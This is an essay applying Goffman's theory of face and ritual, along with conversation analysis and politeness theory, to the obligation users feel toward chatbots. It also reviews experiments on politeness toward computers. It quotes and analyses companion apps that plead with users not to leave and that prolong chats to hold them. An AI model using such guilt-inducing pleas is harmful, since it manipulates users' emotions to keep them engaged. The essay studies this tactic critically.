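# Goffman's interaction ritual and users' sense of obligation to chatbots

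## Face, deference and obligation in Goffman's essays of 1955 and 1956

Interaction rituals are the greetings, thanks, apologies and farewells by which people show regard for one another. "On Face-Work" (1955) and "The Nature of Deference and Demeanor" (1956), two essays by the sociologist Erving Goffman, explain why these ceremonies bind the people who perform them. Goffman reprinted both in *Interaction Ritual* (1967). The essays concern human beings, but chatbots now perform many of the same ceremonies, especially companion apps, which companies sell for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users describe guilt or a sense of duty toward these chatbots.

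Suppose a user tells a companion app that they are heading off for the night, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues collected this example in a study of such apps, and the Harvard Gazette used part of it as the title of its article *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas describes a goodbye as a moment of tension between wanting to go and the norms of politeness. Some people who received pushy replies in the researchers' experiments reported guilt, while others were angry or found the replies creepy. The user has broken no promise and knows that software produced the words. Why could leaving still feel like wronging somebody, and does the explanation require that there be somebody to wrong?

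Goffman explained obligation between people without starting from their feelings. In the introduction to the 1967 volume, he asked how little we need to assume about individuals to explain their orderly behavior in each other's company. He also conceded that there was not much "botanical" about the essays, meaning that they contain little patient collecting of specimens. "On Face-Work" takes its examples from everyday American manners, anthropology and older Western books on China, while the later essay relies on a small hospital study. Both essays supply a vocabulary and a mechanism, with illustrations, but neither includes a test of that mechanism.

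### Line and face

In any encounter a person acts out what Goffman called a line, a pattern of words and acts that expresses a view of the situation and of the people in it, themselves included. People take a line whether or not they mean to. If a dinner guest answers a question about the wine with easy assurance, the rest of the table will assume that the guest more or less chose to act as someone who knows wine, even if the assurance was only nerves. Face is the positive social value that a person claims through the line others take them to be following. Because face depends on what others assume, a person can acquire one by accident and then have to look after it.

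Goffman located face in the flow of events in an encounter, rather than in a person's head or on the body. It becomes apparent only when people interpret the judgments expressed in those events. A person therefore can't maintain face alone, and Goffman described it as a loan that society can withdraw. People still have strong feelings about their own face. They feel good when an encounter gives them a better face than they expected, and hurt when it gives them a worse one. Goffman thought their feelings about other people's faces were just as immediate and spontaneous.

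A person is in wrong face when information comes out about their worth that nobody can fit into the line, even with effort. If the bottle turns out to be cooking wine, the guest who praised it is in wrong face. A person is out of face when they have no suitable line ready at all, which is what many pranks aim to bring about. Either way, the person may well feel ashamed, and looking flustered makes things worse because that doesn't fit the line either. The others at the table also have a problem, because they had prepared to deal with a guest who knew wine.

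### The rules of self-respect and considerateness

The rule of self-respect requires people to live up to a face once they have taken it on. They refuse some acts as beneath them and force themselves to perform others that they find very hard. Goffman remarked that this makes "every man his own jailer", even though he may like his cell. The rule of considerateness requires a person to go to certain lengths to protect the feelings and face of the others present, and to do so willingly, out of identification with them. Someone who can watch another's humiliation and appear unmoved is called heartless.

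Goffman was less clear about how much consideration a given person can claim. In a footnote he quoted a civil servant's cynical joke that a junior clerk's feelings need no regard, while a Permanent Secretary's can outweigh almost anything. Later in the same essay he observed that when someone is powerless to save their own face, the others seem especially bound to protect them. He did not say whether rank or helplessness prevails when the two conflict, which makes the theory difficult to apply to a program that has no rank and whose messages present it as helpless.

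Together, the two rules produce a kind of truce. If the guest claims to know wine and the host claims to be a good cook, self-respect holds each of them to their own claim, and considerateness stops each from discrediting the other's. The guest praises the dry chicken, the host asks for the guest's opinion of the next bottle, and both lines stand, whatever either privately thinks. Goffman called this a "working" acceptance rather than a real one, because it rests on temporary lip service. He also thought it had a conservative effect, because people build their next responses on the lines already taken and so get stuck with them. The guest would find it harder to admit ignorance of wine over dessert than on arrival.

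None of this shows why a particular person protects another's face. The motive may be affection, a belief that the other has a moral right to this protection, or fear of a hostile reaction. Goffman added a different kind of motive, which arises when other people have come to assume that someone is compassionate. That person then has to be considerate to keep their own face. Their considerateness comes indirectly from self-respect and has little to do with the other party's feelings.

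People can exploit the truce, and Goffman's example is a footnote about street salesmen. The salesman takes a line that only a purchase will bear out, perhaps that of a man who can spot a serious buyer, so a refusal would discredit him to his face. Foreseeing this, the reluctant customer may buy to spare him and avoid a scene. The customer need not want the goods or believe the patter to be, in Goffman's phrase, "trapped by considerateness". Goffman gave the case one sentence, as something that salesmen know, and offered no figures on how often it works. Similarly, he noted elsewhere in the essay that in polite society nobody can decline a handshake once it is offered, even if perhaps it should not have been.

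When an app presents itself as needing its user, leaving would discredit the app, just as refusal would discredit the salesman. The parallel holds only if the user treats the app as having a face that leaving could damage, or cares about their own face as someone who would not abandon those in need.

### How people repair a threat to face

Face-work is Goffman's term for whatever people do to keep faces intact, their own and other people's. Much of it consists of avoiding trouble, as when people change the subject or pretend not to notice a rumbling stomach. Goffman also described ways to leave an encounter before it ends without seeming to pass judgment on the others. A person may tell them in advance, so that they "have faces that are prepared for it", or may wait for a lull, when no speaker can take offense. In his account, the farewell itself sums up what the encounter has done to the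 relationship and shows what the parties may expect when they next meet, and its warmth makes up for the harm that separation is about to do. Announcing that one has to go is therefore a courtesy even before anyone responds.

When avoidance fails and the event is too conspicuous to overlook, the participants begin a corrective interchange. It has four classic moves, which Goffman named challenge, offering, acceptance and thanks.

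Suppose Ruth is telling her friend Daniel over lunch about her mother's operation, and he starts reading messages on his phone. Until then, their conversation had sustained an image of Ruth as someone worth listening to. She stops and says she can wait. With this challenge, she calls attention to his misconduct and implies that she still expects to be heard. Daniel puts the phone away and makes an offering. He says he is sorry, and that he was worried because his son's train was late, but that it was still rude of him. The late train gives the act an innocent meaning. Calling himself rude is a small self-punishment, and it also shows that he knows the rule he broke and that Ruth can trust him with it again. (He could also have offered compensation, such as paying for lunch.) Ruth accepts the offering by saying "of course." Daniel thanks her, which completes the sequence, and returns to the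 operation by asking what the surgeon said.

Goffman catalogued ways that real interchanges depart from the model. Daniel might apologize before Ruth says anything, and she can wait a moment as a courtesy to let him. He might suspect that she accepted grudgingly, and apologize again. Or he might go on reading. Then he has called her bluff, and she is left to retaliate or walk out in a huff, either of which will ruin the lunch and possibly the friendship. Offenders are usually quick to apologize partly because they do not want to drive the injured party to that point. A challenge thus has some force before anyone has settled whether it was fair. Goffman was explicit that people first want the situation resolved to everyone's apparent satisfaction, and that apportioning blame correctly is secondary.

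Goffman treated emotions as part of this sequence. He saw anguish at having damaged another's face, and anger at damage to one's own, as moves that fit the logic of the interchange so closely that one could hardly understand them without it. In a footnote, he applied this to children. A child who cries and sulks after a refusal is showing that they already have a face to lose, as well as venting frustration. Sympathetic parents may allow the display because they see in it the beginnings of a social self. So a show of hurt can serve as a claim to have a face, and others may honor that claim well before the claimant is a full participant in social life.

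A person can also, as a tactic, arrange for others to hurt their feelings, accepting some harm to themselves in order to force those others into guilt and remorse that they can't easily discharge. Goffman classed this as an aggressive use of face-work, along with fishing for compliments. All such tactics rely on someone else to be considerate. A plea not to leave fits this pattern closely. It treats a goodbye as an injury, which makes the plea a challenge, and the person leaving then has to make an offering, such as an excuse, an apology or ten more minutes of talk.

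### Obligation, expectation and ceremony

"The Nature of Deference and Demeanor" draws its evidence chiefly from two wards of a research hospital. For two months Goffman shared the social life of Ward A as a "normal control", eating with the patients and sometimes sleeping in a patient's room. On Ward B, where researchers were studying young women with schizophrenia together with their mothers, he spent part of the week as staff sociologist. He reasoned that people society has locked up for spectacular breaches of propriety are a good guide to what the proprieties are. He listed about ten residents, a narrow base for statements about Anglo-American society at large, and the essay's value lies mostly in its distinctions.

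"The Nature of Deference and Demeanor" (1956) starts from the rule of conduct, a guide to action that people recommend because it is suitable or just, whether or not it is pleasant or effective. A rule of conduct affects a person as an obligation, which sets how they must act, and as an expectation, which sets how others must act toward them. One person's obligation is often another's expectation. A nurse, for example, has an obligation to carry out medical orders on her patients and an expectation that they will cooperate, which they in turn are obliged to do. Common courtesies tend to be symmetrical, but some rules are not. In some American hospitals of the time, nurses stood up when a doctor came in, and doctors did not ordinarily stand up for nurses.

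Goffman then pointed out that a person may meet an obligation without feeling it. People perform most rule-governed acts unthinkingly, and when asked why, they answer that they just felt like it or had no reason. They discover the rule only when something blocks the routine and the omission turns out to be shameful. Studies of politeness therefore need to distinguish ritual conduct, meaning the observable acts of greeting, thanking, apologizing and taking leave, from felt obligation, a reported sense of owing the partner something. Counting how many people say "please" to a machine does not measure how many feel they owe it courtesy. Conversely, a person who reports no sense of duty may still be following a rule that they would notice only on breaking it.

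Following a rule also commits a person to an image of themselves as someone who follows it, and others come to see them that way too. Goffman's example is a psychiatrist who first gave therapy as a duty but now needs to give it to remain the person he thinks he is, and who squirms when an employer assigns him to research or to running a ward. Breaking a rule risks discrediting both the person who should have followed it and the person who should have benefited from it. Goffman did not draw this conclusion, but it follows that one source of pressure would remain even if there were no recipient. A woman who thinks of herself as polite has a reason to say goodnight whether she is talking to a person or a chatbot.

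Goffman also distinguishes substantive rules from ceremonial ones. Substantive rules govern matters that people think important in their own right. The rule against theft, for example, protects property, and only incidentally protects the owner's picture of themselves as an owner. Ceremonial rules govern matters that have little or no importance in themselves and count mainly as a way of expressing one's own character or one's appreciation of others. Goffman deliberately put both tipping one's hat and coronations in this category. The two kinds mix in practice, as when an engagement ring has to cost a certain amount before it can convey the right sentiment. A goodbye typed to an app is almost purely ceremonial, because the program will close just as well without it.

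### Deference and the sacred person

Goffman identified two main components of ceremonial activity, demeanor and deference. Demeanor is conduct, mainly dress, bearing and deportment, that shows a person's good or bad social qualities. Deference conveys appreciation of a person to that person, most plainly in salutations, compliments and apologies. People cannot give themselves deference and have to get it from others. Goffman thought this was good for society, which might otherwise break up into isolated individuals, each worshipping themselves.

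Presentational rituals show deference through things people do, and they were common on Ward A. Members of the ward greeted one another in passing, at greater length if they had not met for some time or would not meet again for some time. They complimented a new hairdo whatever they thought of it. Avoidance rituals show deference through what people refrain from doing. Nobody on the ward mentioned that two of the women had been in a state mental hospital unless the women raised it themselves. When one patient said that an outing did not interest her, the others did not challenge her, although they knew that she wanted to go and was ashamed of having no suitable coat.

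Goffman stressed that the two forms of deference conflict. Asking after someone's health, for example, shows concern but also intrudes. On Ward A the group valued joint meals and card games, yet a patient who took a plate to an empty room could count on being left alone. Staff and patients made a point of inviting everyone and of accepting refusals. By that ward's standard, a plea not to leave gets the balance wrong because it has the warmth of a presentational ritual without the respect for another's distance that should go with it.

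Deference usually expresses more feeling than a person has. In the middle-class society Goffman described, a person saying farewell must put some sadness and regret into their voice whether or not they feel any. Recipients know this, and are obliged in turn not to take the performance literally or "force his hand". A host who responded to "I wish I could stay" by trying to stop the guest from leaving would misunderstand the courtesy, which works because neither side tests it.

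To explain why such small things matter so much, Goffman drew on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who treated worship as a group's homage to its own collective life. In a chapter on the soul, Durkheim suggested that each individual's personality is a share of the group's mana, its common store of sacred power. If so, Goffman reasoned, some of the rites that people once performed to the symbols of the group will now go to the individual. In his view, modern secular people have done away with many gods but kept the person as one, who walks about with some dignity and receives many small offerings. He chose the word "ritual" because people must watch the symbolic implications of what they do in the presence of an object that has special value for them, and other people are such objects.

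In the essay's closing paragraph, Goffman suggested that the individual may be so viable a god because he "can actually understand the ceremonial significance of the ..." and can respond to it himself, without a priest. Goffman offered this understanding as a reason people do so well in the role, not as a requirement for receiving ritual. Such a requirement would have been hard to reconcile with what he had written some forty pages earlier.

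In defining deference, Goffman allowed that neither party need be an individual. His examples include two ships that greet each other with four short whistle blasts as they pass, a sailor who salutes the quarterdeck on boarding a ship, and a Catholic who genuflects to the altar. In the last two cases, the recipient is what he called "some object or idol". He set all these cases aside without giving a reason and discussed only deference between individuals. His definition leaves room for them, because deference may honor something that the recipient symbolizes or for which it acts as an agent. But he never explained what obliges the sailor to salute. Since a quarterdeck can't take offense, the obligation presumably comes from the navy, from shipmates who might be watching, or from the sailor's own idea of what a proper sailor does. These cases show that people direct ritual conduct at things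 that understand nothing, but not whether anyone feels guilty toward such a thing rather than toward the people or the god it stands for.

*Ritual Talk* (1989), an article in *Sociology*, points out that Goffman used "ritual" both for the smooth running of everyday encounters and for honoring the selves of the people in them. Between two people, one seldom occurs without the other, because the greeting that opens the conversation also acknowledges the person. With an altar or a program, one might. A user could say hello and thank you to a chatbot because conversations run that way, without honoring anyone.

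### Face-to-face and mediated contact

Goffman opens "On Face-Work" by stating that every person lives in a world of encounters that involve either face-to-face or mediated contact with others. Later in the essay, he writes that most of his analysis applies to both, although mediated dealings are thinner and people have to glean one another's lines from such things as written statements and work records. In direct talk, a glance or a change of tone can convey a judgment, and everyone present can tell that everyone else noticed it.

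Twelve years later, Goffman defined his subject more narrowly. The introduction to the 1967 volume identifies it as events that occur "during co-presence and by virtue of co-presence", and its raw materials as glances, gestures, positionings and spoken remarks. Most readers have followed the introduction. The sociologist Jürgen Raab, who argues that Goffman's work remains relevant to digital media, describes its perspective and concepts as focused on actors who meet in physical co-presence, though he notes that letters and telephone calls also appear in it. In the University of Edinburgh's 2018 review *E. Goffman, Interaction Ritual (1967)*, Inês Silva objects that face cannot end with the encounter, because people keep their self-image, and their image of each other, after they part. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the introduction than to the 1955 essay, which never confined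 face to people in the same room.

A typed conversation falls within the theory in the earlier text, though in a weakened form without glances or tone of voice, but belongs to a neighboring subject in the later one. A chat window is closer to talk than letters are because replies arrive within seconds, so a user who types a goodbye can get an objection before leaving. Unlike conversations with a chatbot, Goffman's mediated cases, letters and telephone calls, had a person at the other end.

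## Why greetings, farewells, thanks and apologies call for a reply: theory from 1956 to 1987

In his essays of the 1950s, Goffman explained why people protect one another's face. Apart from discussing the corrective interchange that follows an offense, he said little about why one ritual calls for another, such as why "good morning" calls for a reply. He took up that question in *Relations in Public* (1971), which has one chapter on supportive interchanges and another on remedial ones.

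### Supportive and remedial interchanges

A supportive interchange begins when one person offers another a small sign of connection, such as a greeting, a compliment or a question about their health. Goffman compared this sign to a gift, which puts the recipient under pressure to give something back. The recipient has to show that they received the message and appreciate it, that the relationship is what the greeter took it to be, and that they are not ungrateful. A nod and a "hi" can do all of this in under a second. If Priya says good morning to a colleague and he doesn't look up, she may wonder whether he dislikes her, and anyone who saw it may wonder about his manners.

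Remedial interchanges deal with possible offenses. The offense need not be real, because people respond to a "virtual offense", Goffman's term for the worst possible reading of an act. They can respond with an explanation, an apology, or a request, which asks permission in advance for what would otherwise be an intrusion. In Goffman's example, one diner asks another to pass the milk, the other says "Here," and the first says "Thanks." *Ritual Talk* points out that the thanks shows the diner knows he has imposed on someone, and also ends the exchange. Often the helper adds "no problem", which plays down the imposition. Goffman called the four moves in the full cycle remedy, relief, appreciation and minimization.

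Goffman described an apology as splitting the self into a part that is to blame and a part that stands back and joins in the blame, which earns the apologizer a way back into good standing. Someone who forgot a friend's dinner party might say, "I'm an idiot, I'd be furious if I were you." This leaves the friend with little to add. If anything, the friend now has to defend the apologizer against the self-criticism by saying that it was only a dinner. In its fullest form, Goffman's apology also includes embarrassment, a promise to behave properly in future, penance and an offer of restitution. Harrison (2017), in *Apologies and Violence in Criminal Justice*, remarks that later scholars came to favor such lists of conditions.

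In Goffman's view, an apology shows that the offender now has the right attitude to the rule; it does not make good the loss. He observed that a person who has interrupted somebody and a person who has run over somebody's dog both have to say much the same thing. An apology made of words alone can therefore be complete, which matters for software that can offer only words.

Other writers have been more specific about what an apology requires of its recipient. The sociologist Nicholas Tavuchis, whom Harrison discusses, described a "moral syllogism" of call, apology and forgiveness. *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, a philosophical article, argues that a successful apology frees others from an obligation to keep their distance from the wrongdoer and makes the wrongdoer personally answerable to the recipient for following the rule from then on. Unlike Goffman's account, which requires only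 the right words at the right moment, this one requires an apologizer whom somebody can later hold to those words.

Goffman also thought an apology should be in proportion to the offense. *Constructing apologies* (Heritage, Raymond and Drew, 2019) describes two attempts to check this against recorded conversation. In the earlier one, Heritage and Raymond ran statistical tests on 102 apologies. Minor slips in the talk itself, such as saying the wrong word, tended to bring a bare "sorry", but larger offenses did not reliably bring larger apologies. The three researchers then examined individual telephone calls and found speakers adjusting their apologies as they spoke. For example, a man asking a doctor to visit his wife in the evening seems to have started to say "I'm afraid" and switched to "I'm sorry".

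In another of their calls, an optician told a customer that he had tried to reach her and got no reply. She said only "Oh dear", which doesn't admit fault, but he excused her as though she had apologized. He evidently thought an apology was due. Recordings like these are better evidence than Goffman's own examples that people treat certain rituals as due, though they can't show what the customer felt.

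### Paired turns and the problem of ending a conversation

Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, who had both studied with Goffman, recorded ordinary conversations, many of them on the telephone, to find out how speakers keep talk orderly. Their *Opening up Closings* (1973) sets out the idea of an adjacency pair, which is two turns by different speakers, one directly after the other, in which the type of the first limits what can properly come second. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or refusal. The basic rule is that once somebody has recognizably produced the first part of a pair, they should stop, and the next speaker should supply a matching second part.

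Schegloff and Sacks (1973) asked why it takes two people to say goodbye, when one could simply announce that the conversation was over. They answered that the second goodbye shows the first speaker that the other person understood the proposal to end the conversation and is willing to go along with it. When someone says goodbye and leaves no room for a reply, others will hear anger or brusqueness in it.

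Turn-taking makes conversations harder to end than they seem. Whenever one person finishes speaking, another may or should begin, and nothing in this arrangement brings the conversation to a stop. A speaker can't end it by going quiet, because the others will attribute the silence to that person, perhaps as a sulk. The parties have to reach a point together where one can finish speaking without prompting the other to begin, and where nobody hears the silence that follows as a failure to answer. They mark that point by exchanging goodbyes. They can't do so at just any moment, because one of them may still have something to say, and some things, such as news, can't wait until the next conversation.

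Speakers therefore lead up to a goodbye with what Schegloff and Sacks called a possible pre-closing. One person says "OK" or "We-ell" with a falling tone and adds nothing more, which leaves the other free to bring up something new. If the other also passes by saying "OK", the goodbyes can follow. Otherwise, the conversation may go on for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing was on page 20.

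People can also give a reason for going. "I gotta go" works almost anywhere and can even interrupt a topic. Many other reasons present leaving as a favor to the other person, as when someone who has received a long-distance call says it must be costing the caller a lot of money. One caller in the recordings learned at the start that her friend was watching the television series *Daktari*, and later ended the call by letting the friend get back to it. Even the final goodbye does not guarantee an ending. In another recording, after both speakers had finished, one of them said hello again, then explained that they had nothing in particular to say and just hadn't felt like hanging up.

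On this account, leaving a conversation politely requires the other party's cooperation. A chatbot ordinarily answers every message, so the user's goodbye will get its second part. But the same reply can also contain a new first part, such as a question about tomorrow. The user then has to answer or be the one who fails to reply, and the program can continue the exchange indefinitely.

Schegloff and Sacks limited their analysis to conversations that people start up and bring to an end. Members of a household, colleagues in a shared office and passengers in a car are in what they called a "continuing state of incipient talk", in which conversation can lapse and resume without greetings or farewells. A user who keeps one chat window open all day may be in a similar state. Such a user might not say goodbye for the same reason that people don't say goodbye to a spouse when they leave the kitchen,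 and missing farewells would then be poor evidence that the user feels no bond.

### How much a goodbye threatens face

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned Goffman's notion of face into a general theory of politeness, which they first published in 1978 and reissued as the book *Politeness* in 1987. They divided face into two wants. Positive face is a person's want for at least some others to approve of them and what they value. Negative face is the want of every "competent adult member" of a society to act without interference. Criticism threatens a hearer's positive face, while an order or a request threatens their negative face. Thanks and apologies threaten the speaker's own face, because a person who says thank you accepts a debt and a person who apologizes admits they were wrong.

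A goodbye chiefly threatens the positive face of the person left behind, because it may suggest that the speaker has had enough of them. A plea not to go threatens the negative face of the person leaving. Politeness at the end of a conversation has to deal with both, and Brown and Levinson proposed a formula for how serious any such threat is:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here *S* is the speaker, *H* is the hearer and *x* is the act. *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is how much of an imposition people in that culture take the act to be. *W* is the total weight of the threat. Brown and Levinson suggested scoring each term from 1 up to some small number. With a scale of 1 to 5 and invented scores, ending a chat might look like this:

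| Ending a chat with | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a shop clerk, after paying | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| a friend, after a relaxed phone call | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| a friend who is describing a breakup | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Brown and Levinson expected people to speak more cautiously as the threat grew. Someone ending a phone call can just say "bye" when the threat is very small. A slightly greater threat calls for some warmth, such as "This was lovely, let's talk on Sunday." The next level calls for an apology for the intrusion ("I'm so sorry, I really have to run"), and the one after that for a hint, such as a remark about an early start tomorrow. When the threat is too great for any of these, the person doesn't perform the act at all, which here means staying on the line.

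The friend appears twice in the table because friendship affects two of the terms in opposite directions. It reduces distance, which makes leaving easier, but it can also give the friend a greater claim on the speaker's time, which makes leaving at a bad moment a larger imposition. The formula therefore cannot predict whether closeness makes it harder to leave until somebody has scored *R*, and anyone who scores *R* after seeing the behavior can choose a score that fits it. Brown and Levinson presented the theory as universal, but other scholars have disputed this.

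More importantly for chatbots, *W* concerns how carefully people word things. On these numbers, a customer words a goodbye to the clerk more carefully than one to the relaxed friend, but that doesn't mean the customer feels a deeper duty to the clerk. Consistent with this, *Ritual Talk* treats ordinary courtesies as what strangers owe one another and proposes that friends show their friendship partly by dropping them. If so, a user who grows attached to a companion app might say please and thank you less often while feeling more obliged to it.

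### Whether talk or ritual comes first

Schegloff eventually concluded that ritual was the wrong place to begin, and explained why in "Goffman and the Analysis of Conversation", a chapter in Drew and Wootton's collection *Erving Goffman* (1988). Goffman had said he wanted to study "moments and their men", not men and their moments, but Schegloff thought Goffman's attachment to face kept him focused on individuals. If people greet and apologize to protect face, the explanation still rests on something individuals want, much as other theories rest on their material interests.

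Goffman had also distinguished the ritual requirements of talk from its "system" requirements, such as taking turns and checking that a message has got through, which he regarded as the sort of thing that might interest a communications engineer. Schegloff replied that turn-taking is as social as anything Goffman studied, and more basic. He asked readers to imagine a society without it. Its members would lose the ability to act together through talk, because they could no longer recognize one remark as a response to another. They would not be especially rude, and could hardly snub each other, since a snub depends on everyone knowing that an answer was due.

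Schegloff also criticized Goffman's evidence in the chapter. He thought that Goffman described scenes briefly and left readers to fill in the rest from memory, and that their success in doing so seemed to prove Goffman right. He quoted a footnote from *Relations in Public* in which Goffman said that his examples were not meant as records of actual events. When Goffman later wrote about slips of the tongue, he used radio announcers, who make elaborate efforts to recover their dignity after a mistake. Schegloff had found few such efforts in ordinary conversation.

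Schegloff described his own chapter as partial and polemical, and it is more persuasive about why people reply than about how they feel when they don't. Somebody who answers "fine, thanks" to "how are you?" need not be protecting anyone's face, because a question makes an answer due next. Paired turns also explain why people notice when no answer comes, but not why they might feel guilty about it. Explaining the guilt requires the further claim that the silence reflected on somebody, either the person who received no answer or the person who gave none, and that was Goffman's subject. The two accounts differ for chatbots, because paired turns give users a reason to answer a greeting whatever they believe about the program's face or their own.

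### Parasocial interaction and the question of reciprocity

Both accounts assume that the two parties respond to each other. In 1956, the year of Goffman's essay on deference, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described a one-sided relationship, which they named parasocial interaction, to explain how television viewers and radio listeners could feel that they knew a performer personally. They wrote that the performer controls the relationship and that it is "not susceptible of mutual development". When a television host says good night to the camera, a viewer may say good night back, but the host can't hear it and the program continues unchanged. Horton and Wohl thought that this intimacy required no obligation or effort from viewers, because they can withdraw at any time.

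Many people now call relationships with chatbots "parasocial". Cambridge Dictionary made the term its word of the year for 2025, and its definition covers bonds with artificial intelligence as well as with celebrities and fictional characters. Jaime Banks (2026) argues in *Ghosting the Machine* that this is a mistake, and that people now use "parasocial" to mean "unreal" when it originally described a structure of communication.

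Banks argues that chatbots fail Horton and Wohl's conditions. Each message in a chat depends on the one before it, so the exchange is not one-sided. The user helps determine what happens next, so the program does not control the exchange alone. Many systems also adapt to their users. Banks adds that users put in effort and feel obligations, including responsibility for whether a chatbot continues to exist and remains intact. If Banks is right, Horton and Wohl's theory gives no reason to expect chatbot users to be as free of duty as television viewers.

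Banks rejects the objection that a chatbot only simulates give and take, arguing that reciprocity requires each party's act to depend on the other's but does not require intentions, equality or a human being. Banks also argues that projecting feelings onto a chatbot does not make the relationship parasocial, since people project feelings onto their dogs too and nobody calls that relationship parasocial.

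This argument succeeds against the word "parasocial", at least as Horton and Wohl defined it, but it shows less about obligation. Banks acknowledges in a footnote that the definition of reciprocity is minimal, and contrasts it with accounts that include understanding and obligation, such as the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's. A thermostat and the person who keeps adjusting it might also meet the minimal definition, yet few people feel they owe a thermostat anything. The comparison with a dog also helps less than it seems to, because most people believe that a dog can suffer. The evidence for obligation therefore has to come from what users report, not from the structure of the exchange.

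Horton and Wohl denied that television viewers were under any obligation because they were free to leave. A chatbot user can leave just as easily by closing the window, but a chatbot can respond when the user says goodbye. A television host could beg the audience to stay, but could not single out the one viewer who had just said good night, or ask that viewer why. A chatbot's reply puts the user back in the position that Schegloff and Sacks described, where it is the user's turn to speak and any silence will be attributed to them.

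### Five predictions about chatbot users

Goffman, who died in 1982, never wrote about chatbots. The five predictions below are inferred from his work and related theories, and he might not have accepted all five.

1. Users will return the rituals that a chatbot displays. A greeting is the first part of a pair, and thanks or an apology also makes some acknowledgment the expected next move. People learned these sequences long before they met a chatbot. The prediction would fail if users who answer a stranger's "hello" routinely ignored the same word from a program, or if a chatbot's own courtesy made no difference to theirs.

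2. Users may return these rituals without any felt obligation. This follows from Goffman's remark that people can meet an obligation without feeling it, and from Schegloff's argument that the organization of talk produces replies by itself. Since it says only that such users can exist, it is easy to confirm. It would lead one to expect plenty of courtesy toward general assistants, the chatbots that companies sell for many tasks, from people who say they owe them nothing.

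3. Felt obligation will grow with closeness and with displays of hurt. A closer relationship gives the other party a larger claim on one's time, the term that Brown and Levinson called *R*. A display of hurt works as a claim to have a face, in the way that Goffman described for a sulking child. Closeness may at the same time make users less formal, so a drop in pleasantries would not count against the prediction. A finding that long-term users of companion apps feel no more obliged than newcomers would.

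4. Breaches will bring guilt and repair. A user who ignores a companion app for a week, insults it or leaves in the middle of its story should sometimes feel bad about it, and should then do what people do with each other: explain, apologize or make it up to the other party. Repair is the more telling sign, because an apology to a program that has not asked for one is hard to put down to the pull of a paired turn. Some users will get angry instead. Goffman's theory allows for that too, since a plea to stay can offend the user's own face.

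5. Felt obligation will weaken when users believe that nobody can be hurt, except where self-respect sustains it. The rule of considerateness should lose its hold on a user who is convinced that the program has no feelings or face to protect. The rule of self-respect has no such condition, as with the woman who says goodnight to a chatbot because she thinks of herself as polite. The exception makes this the hardest of the five to refute, because anyone could credit whatever guilt remains to self-respect. A fair test would have to measure the two separately, for instance by asking users whether they felt they had let the chatbot down or had let themselves down.

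## Politeness toward computers and robots: experiments from 1966 to 2023

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an account of ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in the user's text and turned them into a question or an invitation to say more, so a user who complained about their mother might get a question about the rest of the family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it herself and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. People often retell this story to illustrate how readily users treat a program as company. But it is only an anecdote, and the secretary wanted privacy, which people also want when they write in a diary. We don't know whether she would have felt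 rude if she had walked off mid-conversation.

### A computer that asks how it did

Controlled experiments began in the 1990s at Stanford University, where Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues tested whether findings about how people treat one another still held when a computer replaced one of the people. They called this approach "computers are social actors". One such finding is that people speak more kindly of a performance when the performer asks them about it. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate this with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds how he was doing. Most people would tell him he was doing fine, but might give a franker answer to a pollster who phoned that evening.

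Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people would show a computer the same courtesy. Each of 30 participants sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then set a test. While marking the test, the computer praised its own teaching with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well". Everyone saw the same facts and got the same score. A third of the participants then rated the computer on the same machine, a third on an identical machine elsewhere, and a third on paper.

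Participants who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it more favorably than either of the other groups, and their ratings varied less. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the original study's average ratings as 5.6 for those who answered on the same computer and 4.5 for those who answered on a different computer. A second study, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

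The experiment resembles the dinner where the host claims to be a good cook and then asks about the chicken. The computer is programmed to describe itself as a good teacher, and the user can either go along with the claim or contradict it on the spot. The effect appeared even in the first study, where the screen showed plain text that used "this computer" and never "I". Reeves and Nass found that people were no more polite to a computer with a voice than to one that used only text.

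The participants were also unlikely to be confused about what a computer is, since they all used one daily and many wrote programs. When the researchers explained their prediction, every participant said they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass concluded that the politeness was unconscious.

Colleagues suggested that the participants were being polite to the programmer rather than to the computer. Reeves and Nass replied that nobody reported having thought about the programmer. They added that participants who had used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both, so if they had been sparing that person's feelings, they should have been just as kind on the second machine. The second reply is much better, because the first relies on the participants' accounts of their own thoughts, which the researchers had refused to accept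 when the same people denied being polite.

In a review of *The Media Equation*, the computer scientist Paul Dourish made a broader criticism. He pointed out that social action unfolds in everyday interaction, and that sociologists have long criticized laboratory studies of this kind for missing it. The objection has some force here, because someone who fills in a questionnaire for a machine they will never use again has little reason to be frank, and the experiment doesn't test what the same person would do after a month with it.

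### Favors for a helpful computer

Giving a computer a kind rating takes no effort. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether people would do work for a computer that had helped them, and assigned 76 participants to one of four conditions. First, the computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. Then a computer asked for help in return, supposedly to build a color palette that matched human perception. Participants could compare as many colors for it as they liked. Half of them did this on the computer they had just used, and half on an identical one.

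After useful help, people who stayed at the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved to the other one made 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. After mediocre help, people who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which the researchers called retaliation. These results fit Goffman's comparison of a courtesy to a gift.

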